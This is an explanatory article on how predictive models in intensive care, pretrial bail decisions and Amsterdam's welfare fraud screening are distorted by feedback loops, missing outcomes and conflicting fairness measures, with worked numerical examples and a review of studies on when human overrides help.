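*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, a 2025 article, gives an example involving ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. Doctors reserve ECMO for patients with at least a 10 percent predicted chance of survival. If a model puts stem-cell transplant patients below that threshold, they stop receiving ECMO and more of them may die. ECMO may later improve enough to save such patients, but nobody will notice, because none of them receive it.

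### Accuracy as the wrong aim

Zezulka and Genin object that when predictions change outcomes, a developer should not aim only for predictions that come true. In the gradual pneumonia example, a developer with that aim would choose a forecast of 12.5 percent, which would be correct, but asthmatics would die as a result. Perdomo himself raises a related doubt in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025). He finds predictors that shape outcomes and still pass computational tests against those outcomes, then asks whether such predictors are valuable.

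One alternative is to choose whichever predictions lead to the best results. Zezulka and Genin reject this too, because it treats doctors and caseworkers as people to be steered. Staff who notice that a developer has shifted the predicted risks will discount them. The approach also requires someone to decide what counts as a good result before the modelling starts, although officials often want predictions to help them debate that question.

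One proposed solution is to predict a different quantity accurately. "This patient is at high risk" can mean that her risk is high whatever the doctors do, unless they intervene, or if they proceed as usual. A standard model estimates the last, but users easily mistake it for one of the others. In the pneumonia example, 20 percent is exactly the risk for asthmatics if doctors send them home, even though it is wrong as a forecast for those they admit.

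The same confusion affects social services. Zezulka and Genin found in Swiss data that jobseekers at high risk of long-term unemployment had been less likely to get places on the most effective training programmes, although they stood to benefit most. An official who takes their risk score to mean "high risk whatever we do" would give the places to others and so confirm the prediction.

### Predicting the outcome under each treatment

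The remedy is to predict two risks instead of one, the risk with the treatment and the risk without it. Zhang and Coston tested whether language models would write code to predict the risk without treatment. Predicting both risks requires records in which similar patients received different treatments. It also assumes, as their code does, that no unrecorded reason for treating a patient is related to the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest using either large randomised trials of the treatment with detailed patient data or ordinary records for which that assumption is plausible.

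The Pittsburgh records did not allow this. They covered only hospital patients, so they contained no outcomes for patients at home, with or without asthma. Better statistical methods could not have recovered the 20 percent in the worked example.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, a 2026 article, suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions have influenced, and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis. This would slow the feedback loop but leave less data. It also assumes that doctors did not choose those patients for signs of strength that nobody recorded.

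### Models that people can read and correct

Caruana and colleagues returned to the Pittsburgh data with a model that adds up separate contributions from each input and from a few pairs of inputs:

$$g(E[y])=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i\neq j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here *g* converts a probability into log odds, and each *f* is a curve or heat map that a doctor can inspect. On these data, the model was readable without being less accurate. Its AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for random forests, which average many decision trees, and 0.843 for logistic regression.

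The model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk. A doctor can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. In the worked example, deleting it would give asthmatics a predicted risk of about 12 percent, enough to get them admitted but still far below 20 percent. The right value has to come from medical knowledge. If developers instead drop asthma from the inputs and retrain the model, related inputs such as wheezing may take over part of its effect.

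Someone also has to notice the problem. The new model predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. The 1990s team had missed both patterns, even though it had chosen a readable model. The asthma rule was easy to question because it contradicted medical sense. A doctor who read the cancer model would find nothing to correct, because it would correctly show that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner.

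Inspecting the model also showed that its inputs reflected doctors' judgement. It predicted a lower risk for patients without a recorded blood urea test, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, distinguish this from leakage of information that isn't yet available at the time of prediction. A missing test can be a legitimate input if the model runs after doctors have chosen their tests. But if it runs when patients arrive, nobody has been tested yet, so the model lowers everyone's predicted risk.

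Yang and colleagues want developers to check before deployment whether the information a model's performance depends on is available when staff most need help, and whether validation shows that the model still works when that information changes. They cite a study of about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models using only administrative data and records of staff activity performed nearly as well as published models that used full records. Staff activity is evidently very informative, but the result doesn't show how much any particular model depends on it.

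Those questions would not have exposed the asthma problem, because a history of asthma is known before anyone examines the patient. Yang and colleagues therefore regard the effect of treatment on outcomes as a separate, causal issue that needs its own study design.

### Trials of the decision rule

The most direct test is a randomised trial. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster trial, which randomly assigns clinicians, rather than patients, to receive the predictions or not. The trial measures how the predictions affect treatment and survival, so it works even if people can't interpret the model or the old records omit some of the reasons for treatment. Other changes in care can distort a before-and-after comparison like the one for Epic's first sepsis model.

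A trial needs enough clinicians and patients to detect a difference. Even then, the average result can hide harm to a small group. If the pneumonia model had saved 15 of the other 900 patients while 12 more asthmatics died, the trial would have shown a net benefit. Researchers therefore have to choose in advance which groups to examine separately. They also need some assurance that the model is safe before they expose anyone to it, which is why the Pittsburgh team would not test its neural networks in a trial.

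## Risk scores for release before trial

Many US judges now consult a risk score when they decide whether to jail a defendant before trial. A jailed defendant can't miss a hearing or commit a crime in the street, so court records don't show what he would have done if released. Hospital records have a lesser form of this problem, because treatment can make a dangerous illness look mild. Risk scores do much better than judges in simulations, but they have had much less effect in courts, where judges can overrule them.

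### What the judge decides

A judge at a bail hearing decides what happens to the defendant until the case ends, not whether he is guilty or how to punish him. She can release him on his own recognizance, which means on a promise to return, or add conditions such as drug treatment or regular reports to an officer. She can also set money bail or keep him in jail. Money bail often has the same effect as detention, because defendants who can't raise the deposit stay in jail.

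The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), whose thresholds Wang and colleagues criticised, predicts three events before trial: failure to appear in court, new criminal activity and new violent criminal activity. These targets are close to what the judge cares about, but they are proxies. Courts learn about arrests, but some people who are arrested are innocent, and many crimes never lead to an arrest. A defendant who fails to appear may have fled or may have missed a bus. COMPAS, a commercial tool, also scores the risk of reoffending and is best known for a dispute about its fairness to Black defendants.

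### The missing outcomes

Selective labels affect both the training and the testing of such a model. Suppose 100 defendants have identical inputs. The judge jails 20 of them because they made threats in the courtroom, and 8 of the 80 she releases commit an offence. A model trained on the released defendants gives everyone with those inputs a risk of 10 percent. If half of the jailed defendants would also have offended, a court that released all 100 because of the model's score would see 18 offences instead of the predicted 10. If the jailed defendants had instead been less likely to offend than those she released, the model would overstate the risk.

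There is no record of what a jailed defendant would have done if released, but a released defendant could not have committed an offence outside if the judge had jailed him. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used this asymmetry to compare a model with judges in 758,027 New York City cases. Courts there assign cases to judges more or less at random, so all judges see similar defendants, but some release many more than others.

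For example, suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 1,000 cases. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, and 135 of them fail to appear. The strict judge releases 800, and 104 fail to appear. The model then selects 100 of the lenient judge's 900 released defendants to jail. If 45 of those 100 had failed to appear, 90 failures remain among the other 800. Following the model's selections would jail as many people as the strict judge did, with 14 fewer failures to appear, and the comparison uses only recorded outcomes.

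The New York judges released 48.5 percent of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1 percent. Of those released, 56.3 percent failed to appear in court and 62.7 percent were re-arrested. Stricter judges drew their additional detainees from the whole range of predicted risk instead of starting with the riskiest remaining defendants. With the model's ranking, they could have achieved the same reduction in crime by jailing about half as many extra people.

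In a broader simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues re-ranked all defendants by predicted risk. Crime fell by up to 24.7 percent with no change in the number jailed, or the number jailed fell by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in crime. These figures are less well supported than the comparison between judges, because the simulation released some defendants whom judges had jailed, and the team had to estimate their behaviour from released defendants with similar records. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, notes that the study measured crime primarily as failure to appear.

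The review also describes a model from the same study that was trained only to imitate the judges' decisions, yet reduced crime more than the judges did. Such a model can't have better information about risk than the judges had, but it applies their usual habits consistently. The judges therefore seem to have lost accuracy when they departed from their own habits, perhaps because they reacted to vivid but uninformative details.

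### Aims outside the target

A judge who looks like a poor predictor may be weighing outcomes that the model doesn't predict. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the problem of omitted payoffs. The right risk threshold for release depends on how much jail would harm the defendant and his family, which differs from person to person.

Suppose misconduct does 10 units of harm, while jail does 3 units of harm to a single mother with a job and 1 unit to a man with neither work nor dependants. A 30 percent risk of misconduct then has an expected harm of 3 units, so the judge should release the mother if her risk is below 30 percent. By the same calculation, the judge should release the man if his risk is below 10 percent. If their actual risks are 25 and 15 percent, the judge should release the mother and jail the man. A study that evaluates the judge's decisions on misconduct alone will count this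 as an error, because the mother is the riskier of the two.

Kleinberg and colleagues tested two versions of the problem, in which judges care mainly about violent crime or about racial inequality in jail. In the simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the model could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities. These checks cover aims that appear in court records, but not a judge's unrecorded concern for a defendant's job or child. *Man and machine* also describes work on the same New York data in which the effect of replacing all human decisions depends on assumptions about policy preferences.

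*From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) objects more broadly that all such studies reduce a case to a single prediction target and obscure how decisions accumulate from one hearing to the next. For example, a defendant in jail may be more willing to accept a plea offer, and the resulting conviction will then count against him at his next bail hearing. A measure that stops at the trial date leaves out both effects.

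### What happened when courts used scores

A simulation shows what would happen if the court always followed the model's recommendations, but in practice the judge may ignore them. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the effect of giving judges the recommendation. Judges received the PSA in randomly chosen cases, then decided in every case between cash bail and a "signature bond", the county's name for release on recognizance.

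Imai and colleagues reported preliminary results in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). The PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. There were hints that it made decisions more lenient for women at every level of risk and stricter for men with high scores, which would widen an existing gap between the sexes. It had no substantial effect on racial differences. They also calculated which decisions would best balance misconduct against unnecessary harshness, and concluded that the PSA's recommendations may be too severe unless a county considers misconduct very harmful.

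Little change in the decisions doesn't rule out an improvement, since the judge could have set cash bail equally often but for different people. To find out, one has to count needless cash bail, and that again depends on unrecorded outcomes. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a later analysis by the trial team, avoids the difficulty by measuring only the difference between the two arms of the trial. Write *D* = 1 if the judge sets cash bail, and *Y*(0) = 1 if the defendant would misbehave on a signature bond. The share of cases with needless cash bail is

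$$P(D=1,\,Y(0)=0) = P(D=1) - P(Y(0)=1) + P(D=0,\,Y(0)=1)$$

The court knows the first and last terms but not the middle one, the share of all defendants who would misbehave. Random assignment makes that share equal in both arms on average, so it cancels in the subtraction. Suppose each arm has 1,000 cases. Without the score, the judge sets cash bail in 300, and 140 of the other 700 defendants misbehave. With the score, she sets it in 280, and 150 of the other 720 misbehave. The score leads to 10 more mistaken releases and 10 fewer needless bails, so the total number of errors is the same.

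The analysis found that the PSA's recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and that following the recommendations alone would generally have produced worse decisions than the judge made with or without the score. The evidence for the second finding is less direct, because the trial had no arm in which the court always followed the PSA.

Kentucky made a risk score a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that judges changed how they set bail, but they released only slightly more defendants and returned to their old habits over time. Missed hearings and pretrial crime also rose. Alex Albright, who studied the same law, found that judges overrode the recommendation against money bail more often for Black defendants of moderate risk than for similar white defendants.

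*Man and machine* concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The gains in the New York simulation depended on judges following the ranking, and in Kentucky even a law requiring judges to consider the score had little lasting effect.

### Are the judges right to overrule the score?

Low compliance with a risk score is a loss only if judges' overrides are worse than the score's recommendations. A judge may know a decisive fact that the score leaves out, as in Meehl's broken-leg example, and laws that require human oversight assume that people will catch such cases. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured how often judges' overrides improved the outcome.

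One study covered 62 judges and 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city that had developed its own risk score and updated it several times. The score recommended detention for about 16 percent of defendants. Judges overrode 54 percent of the recommendations to detain, mostly to release the person, and 12 percent of the recommendations to release.

An override can reflect a taste for leniency instead of a different view of the risk. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the score at the judge's own release rate. Let *Y*\* be 1 if a defendant would miss a hearing or be arrested again after release, and let *s*(*j*) be the cut-off at which the score would release as many people as judge *j*. The judge's effect on accuracy is

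$$\Delta_j = E[Y^* \mid \text{judge } j \text{ releases}] - E[Y^* \mid \text{score} \le s(j)]$$

A judge who agrees with the score's ranking but prefers to release more people gets a value of zero. A positive value means that she chose worse than if she had followed the score.

The last term includes people whom judges jailed, so the economists had to estimate it. The city assigned judges to shifts in a way that made their cases comparable. Suppose that, among defendants with risk scores below some cut-off, judges who release 80 percent see misconduct in 12 percent of the people they release, and judges who release 90 percent see it in 13 percent. Extending a line through those two points to a release rate of 100 percent gives 14 percent, an estimate for the whole group. The economists repeated this for many cut-offs. Many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the lines usually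 didn't have to extend far.

About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the score, and the other 10 percent did better. On average, the decisions of the judges who did worse raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. A more complex machine-learning model would have beaten 95 percent of the judges, but it would have lowered misconduct by only another 0.4 percentage points, so a simple points system achieved most of the possible reduction.

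The economists also estimated that 69 percent of the judges did worse than a coin toss, but this estimate is less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. Misconduct was 15.9 percent among released defendants, compared with an estimated 14.7 percent if the court had released everyone. Since the court released 83 percent of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9 percent of the jailed defendants would have misbehaved if released. But the 14.7 percent estimate has a standard error of 1 point, which becomes about 6 points for the smaller jailed group. Extending the line differently gives 13.5 percent overall and an implausible 2 percent for the jailed group. By contrast, the share of judges who did worse than the score stayed at 87 percent or more when the economists made weaker assumptions about the jailed defendants.

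Omitted payoffs (aims that the score leaves out) are a less convincing defence of judges in this city than in New York, because its judges may consider only the risk of misconduct. The results were similar when the economists counted only violent offences or weighted each offence by its social cost. Judges who beat the score on accuracy also tended to do better on racial fairness. Some judges may still have pursued aims that the law forbids, but they would then have failed at their legal task.

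### What the better judges did

The better judges didn't override the score less often than the others, or for defendants with different recorded characteristics. The only trait that predicted which judges were better was a past career in law enforcement. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Experience, sex, race, political party and having a law degree weren't predictive.

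The difference seems to lie in how judges used information outside the score. Angelova and colleagues built models that predicted each group's decisions from the score's inputs alone, and both models did slightly worse than the score. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so they must have added something useful. The other judges did worse than their model, as the New York judges had. This weaker group was more likely to jail people who had no telephone or lived out of state, although those facts did little to predict risk. It was also more likely to release people for whom a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to others, which did predict misconduct.

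Vivid events affected the weaker judges too. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. Yet these occasional cases carried almost no information about the next defendants, and another judge had usually made the original release decision. The better judges' release rate didn't change significantly after such cases.

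In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money when setting bail, while the others gave more to demographic factors such as race. Their decisions fit these answers. At the same level of risk, the better judges set money bail 9.9 percentage points less often, ordered supervision 12.8 points more often, and imposed drug or alcohol conditions 9.3 points more often.

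Those conditions complicate the finding, because supervision or treatment may prevent misconduct. Suppose two judges release the same people, but one orders reminders and check-ins that lead more of them to attend court. The misconduct rate among her defendants will be lower, and the method will count this as better prediction. Part of the better judges' advantage may therefore come from what they did for defendants after choosing whom to release. That would still be a good reason to keep judges involved, but it would not show that they predict better than the score.

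A court also can't easily reserve overrides for its best judges, because the estimates for individual judges are too noisy to rank them reliably. Even the "better" group in these comparisons includes every judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the score was below 90 percent, so some of its members probably did worse. Performance was fairly stable over time, though. On average, a judge who did 1 point worse than the score in the first half of her cases did about 0.7 points worse in the second.

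These results don't necessarily conflict with those from Dane County, where the algorithm alone did worse than the judge, because the two studies tested different things. In Dane County, the analysts tested the PSA's recommendations at the PSA's own threshold, which may be too severe. Angelova and colleagues moved the threshold to match each judge and tested only the ranking. A score can rank defendants better than a judge does and still produce worse recommendations if its designers put the cut-off in the wrong place. The two places also used different tools, and the mid-Atlantic city had fitted its score to local defendants.

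### When the score itself is wrong

Evidence from child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more favourable to human judgement. Screeners there use a risk score to help decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the software show wrong scores for some children. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova used the fault as a natural experiment in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). They found that screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval.

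The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of override. The screeners could notice when a score didn't fit what the caller had told them. In the bail study, the score was working as designed, and most judges tried to improve on it and failed. People who can spot a faulty score can't necessarily improve on a correct one. The screeners' study also treated the corrected score as the right answer, so it doesn't show that their overrides would have beaten that score.

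Whether overrides help depends on how often the score is badly wrong. Suppose a faulty input corrupts 20 of every 1,000 scores, and staff correct 14 of the resulting errors. They also override 18 percent of the other 980 scores, or about 176, and one in ten of those overrides introduces an error. Overrides therefore correct 14 errors but add about 18. If the fault affects 40 scores instead and staff catch the same share of errors, they correct 28 and add about 17, so overrides reduce the total number of errors.

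People who override a score also need access to the context that is supposed to make their judgment useful. The screeners had the content of the call. The bail judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing. The hearing itself lasted less than five minutes, with the defendant on a video link, and the judge usually asked no questions. The judges had some facts that the score left out, but few chances to discover an unusual one that would justify overriding it. Better overrides might require longer hearings as well as better judges.

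The evidence favours limiting staff overrides to scores that rest on a wrong input or conflict with a specific, checkable fact. A general impression that the defendant is riskier than his score indicates is a poor reason to depart from it, at least for most judges in this city. Neither study tested such a rule, and a judge might describe her general impression as a specific fact.

### Testing a score before a new court adopts it

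Comparisons between judges use a court's own records. A court that wants to adopt a score from elsewhere has no record of outcomes under that score, and its defendants may differ from those in the original data. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, propose a way to estimate a model's error at a new site from labelled cases at the old site and unlabelled cases at the new one. Their method jointly corrects for selective labels and differences in inputs between the sites. They tested it on intensive care patients, whose outcomes go unrecorded when doctors don't order a laboratory test.

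Let *L* be the model's error on a case, and let *D* be 1 if the old site recorded the outcome. For a case with inputs *x*, write *a*(*x*) and *b*(*x*) for how common such cases are at the old and new sites, and *q*(*x*) for the chance that the old site recorded the outcome. The expected error at the new site is then an average over the old site's cases:

$$\text{error at new site} = E_{\text{old}}\left[L \times \frac{b(x)}{a(x)} \times \frac{D}{q(x)}\right]$$

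The first fraction gives more weight to kinds of cases common at the new site, and the second to kinds whose outcomes the old site rarely recorded. Suppose a model's error is 10 percent for younger patients and 30 percent for older ones. At the old hospital, 80 percent of patients are younger, and the hospital records outcomes for 90 percent of younger patients and 30 percent of older ones. At the new hospital, 60 percent of patients are older, so the true error there is 22 percent.

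| Correction | Estimated error at the new hospital |
|---|---|
| None | 11.5% |
| Selective labels only | 14.0% |
| Shift only | 16.7% |
| Both | 22.0% |

In practice, nobody knows the weights exactly, and a few very large ones can make the estimate erratic. Ulichney and Coston therefore also fit a model that predicts the size of the error from a patient's inputs. They average this model's predictions over the new site's patients, then use the weighted labelled cases to correct its mistakes. The remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in the weights and the model, so it is small if both are roughly right.

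The method needs four assumptions:

- Among cases with the same inputs, whether the old site recorded the outcome is unrelated to what the outcome was.
- The same inputs carry the same risk at both sites.
- Every kind of case at the old site had some chance of a recorded outcome.
- No kind of case is vastly more common at the new site than at the old one.

Data can partly check the third assumption, but they can't confirm the first two.

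For their main test, Ulichney and Coston used real patients from four US hospitals but simulated the outcomes, so they would know the true error. They made older patients' outcomes riskier and less likely to be recorded. Their method had the least bias at all three hospitals whose patients differed from those at the training hospital. Its typical total error was among the lowest, but a method that corrected only for shift did about as well at one hospital, and one that corrected only for selective labels did about as well at another. At the third, the uncertainty was too large to tell which method was best.

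They then used real laboratory results, such as a marker of heart failure. At two of the hospitals, correcting for selective labels alone gave a much lower estimate of the error for that marker than correcting for both problems. Nobody knows the results of tests that doctors never ordered, so the comparison can't show which estimate was right.

When Ulichney and Coston simulated a hidden factor that affected both the outcome and whether anyone recorded it, every method became biased, and a strong hidden factor made them all unreliable. Bail decisions probably involve such factors. The better judges in the mid-Atlantic city used information outside the score to decide whom to release, and the first assumption fails whenever that information predicts misconduct and is missing from the data. Comparing judges with different release rates can account for this hidden information, but only after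 the new court has released its own defendants and recorded what they did.

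## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

From 2019 to 2023, the city of Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications its staff should investigate. The city left out inputs such as gender and nationality, asked outsiders to review the plan, tested the model for bias and corrected much of what it found. New biases appeared when the city tried the model on live applications, and it dropped the project. Welfare offices and bail courts have similar gaps in their records. A welfare office seldom learns whether an application was wrong unless someone investigates it. Welfare offices also have to decide what it means to treat groups equally, and common measures of this can contradict each other.

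### Which applications to investigate

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each application for welfare and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can ask for bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit the home unannounced. An investigation can delay money the applicant badly needs. Investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of cases, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The article comes from a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

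The city wanted Smart Check to replace caseworkers in choosing whom to investigate, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases. It projected savings of 2.4 million euros a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection. Applicants who receive too much have to pay back the excess, and Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes preventing such debts as the main aim.

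The model was trained to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label that covered mistakes as well as fraud. According to Lighthouse Reports' methodology, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city admitted that its staff interpreted this label subjectively. The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these cases had the label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of the city's beneficiaries.

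Smart Check used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city excluded age, gender and nationality, and tried to exclude stand-ins such as postcodes. It chose an explainable boosting machine, which, like the readable pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, adds up a separate contribution from each input. A score above 0.56 triggered a check. One employee then decided whether the application deserved investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the final decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register.

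### Reviewers and the client council

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The city also assessed its effects on privacy and human rights. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs a University of Amsterdam laboratory that the city consulted, warns that if caseworkers had wrongly penalised one ethnic group more often than others, the training data could lead the model to associate that group with more fraud.

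The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, opposed the model and in March 2022 advised the city to stop. According to a summary on the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the council thought that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory and that there was too little transparency and democratic control. It also thought the city was processing a lot of personal data to find a small number of irregularities, since only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

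A low base rate makes it hard to flag irregular applications accurately. Suppose 3 percent of applications are irregular and a model catches 60 percent of them. For at least half of its flags to be right, it can flag no more than 1.9 percent of the other applications. Smart Check looked for honest mistakes as well as fraud, so its base rate was probably higher than the council's figure.

The city responded by removing age and reducing the number of inputs, but continued with the project. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, said all its members opposed the model. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that any version would have won the council's support.

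### Four measures of equal treatment

In May 2022 the city tested its first model on about a year of recent applications. Experts re-examined the cases the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14 percent more often than women.

Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under the first model. In the table, "innocent" means the application did not deserve investigation.

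| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Innocent people flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Innocent people flagged, as a share of all innocent people | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Innocent people flagged, as a share of all flagged people | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but against Dutch applicants by the fourth, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong.

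The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Non-Dutch applicants were 29 percent worse off by that measure, but 70 percent worse off by the third. The figures imply that about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants in these data and 47 percent of the Dutch applicants deserved investigation. A smaller share of the non-Dutch group was therefore innocent, and each innocent applicant in that group ran a higher risk of a false flag. If the labels reflected caseworkers' prejudice, some of that difference in base rates was not real.

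Unequal base rates are also the reason why the measures conflict, as the formula for PPV implies. With *p* as a group's base rate, solving that formula for the false alarm rate, also called the false positive rate (FPR), gives

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{sensitivity}$$

If a model has a positive predictive value of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 0.6 in each of two groups, and the base rates of fraud are 20 and 10 percent, it flags 15 percent of innocent people in the first group and 6.7 percent in the second.

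This result came out of a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score used in US courts. The news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were much more likely than white defendants to have received a high score. The score's maker replied that a high score meant roughly the same risk of reoffending in both groups. Researchers then showed that both claims could be true, because recorded reoffending was more common among the Black defendants.

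A developer can equalise both PPV and the false positive rate by letting sensitivity differ between groups. In the example, the model would have to catch 27 percent of irregular applications in the first group and 60 percent in the second. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps together, and a perfect one would raise no false flags in either group, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem when it says that reducing one kind of bias always increases another. But a developer who only moves errors from one group to another does face this trade-off.

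### Correcting the training data

The city tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training data, or counting some past cases more heavily than others. Suppose the records contain 100 Western applicants, of whom 40 deserved investigation, and 100 non-Western applicants, of whom 60 did. A developer can give a weight of 1.25 to the 40 Western cases that deserved investigation and the 40 non-Western cases that did not, and a weight of 0.83 to all the others. Each group then counts as 50 cases that deserved investigation and 50 that did not, so the model has no difference between the groups to learn. Without reweighting, it could have learned that difference even though it never receives nationality as an input, because other inputs, such as the number of addresses, correlate with nationality.

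After the correction, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants in the test applications, and in internal tests it was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. The city corrected only for nationality. Men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, and full-time parents were at a greater disadvantage than before.

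Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal totals could hide bias against smaller groups, such as women with a migration background. A city can test each combination of traits it thinks of, but narrower groups contain fewer people, which makes the results less certain.

### The live pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 applications through Smart Check in the pilot, which openresearch.amsterdam dates from April to August 2023. According to Lighthouse Reports, the number of investigations mostly rose, and the share that found something barely changed compared with the caseworkers' selection. The model wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Both biases were the reverse of those in the first model.

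The city's summary on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable. It says that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and raised fewer false alarms, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The accounts may disagree partly because there was no clear comparison. The Pulitzer Center article says that a person reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, any claim about which did better depends on caseworkers' results from an earlier period, with different applicants.

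The journalists' evidence also has limits. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them only totals. The city also could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the extra investigations probably happened because the threshold was too low, since cases that deserved investigation were much more common in the training data than among applicants. If they made up half of the training data but only 7 percent of new applications, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a true probability of about 9 percent, all else being equal. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but there is no reason to expect that it would have made the groups equal.

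### Why the bias reversed

Nobody has established why the correction failed to carry over. Reweighting balances a model on the data it learns from, and that balance can depend on errors that happen to cancel. Suppose a corrected model wrongly flags 8 in 100 applicants in both groups. Unusual savings account for 6 of the 8 false flags among Dutch applicants and 2 of the 8 among non-Dutch applicants, and frequent moves account for the rest. If a shift in the inputs then doubles the false flags for savings and halves those for moves, the same model wrongly flags 13 in 100 Dutch applicants and 7 in 100 non-Dutch applicants.

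The standard for a false flag may also have changed. A flag counted as false when staff decided that the application did not deserve investigation, and they had no precise definition of "deserving investigation". If they dismissed flags on women or Dutch applicants more readily during the pilot than in the earlier tests, the measured bias would reverse even if the model flagged the same people.

The difference between men and women could also be due to chance. Suppose the 1,600 applicants were half men and half women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men and 12.2 percent of the women. The women's rate would be 22 percent higher, a difference of about 18 people. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in six. The pilot was therefore too small to give strong evidence of bias against women or to rule it out.

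### The decision to stop

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not be sure the model did not discriminate. De Zwart had recommended ending it earlier that month, arguing that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment.

De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. More data would have helped, because in the example above, three times as many applications would make chance an unlikely explanation for a gap of the same size. But a longer pilot would have exposed more people to needless investigations. The city could have avoided some of that risk by testing the model without consequences for applicants, as it had in 2022.

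The project cost the city an estimated 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, learned of it only in March 2023, after the city had worked on it for years. She and some colleagues thought the city might have spent the money better on personal contact with residents.

Unequal treatment continued after the city stopped the model. While developing Smart Check, the city had also tested its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and non-Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objects that the city went back to the caseworkers' process without correcting it. Van der Vliet, on the other side of the debate, says her council had always called that process discriminatory. The comparison with caseworkers is among the project's most useful results, because few agencies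 measure their staff's bias before they introduce a model.

### The childcare scandal, Rotterdam and Sweden

Amsterdam was cautious because of worse failures elsewhere in the Netherlands. From 2013 the national government used an algorithm to predict childcare benefit fraud, with risk factors such as low income and dual nationality. Nature's *To make AI fair, here's what we must learn to do* reports that the government demanded years of payments back without waiting for proof, that 25,000 parents were affected, and that more than 1,000 children were placed in foster care. The Pulitzer Center article puts the number of wrongly accused parents at nearly 35,000. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amnesty International (2023) acknowledges that the algorithm was only one cause. False flags did so much damage because officials treated suspicion as guilt, whereas in Amsterdam several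 employees had to examine a case before the city could refuse a benefit.

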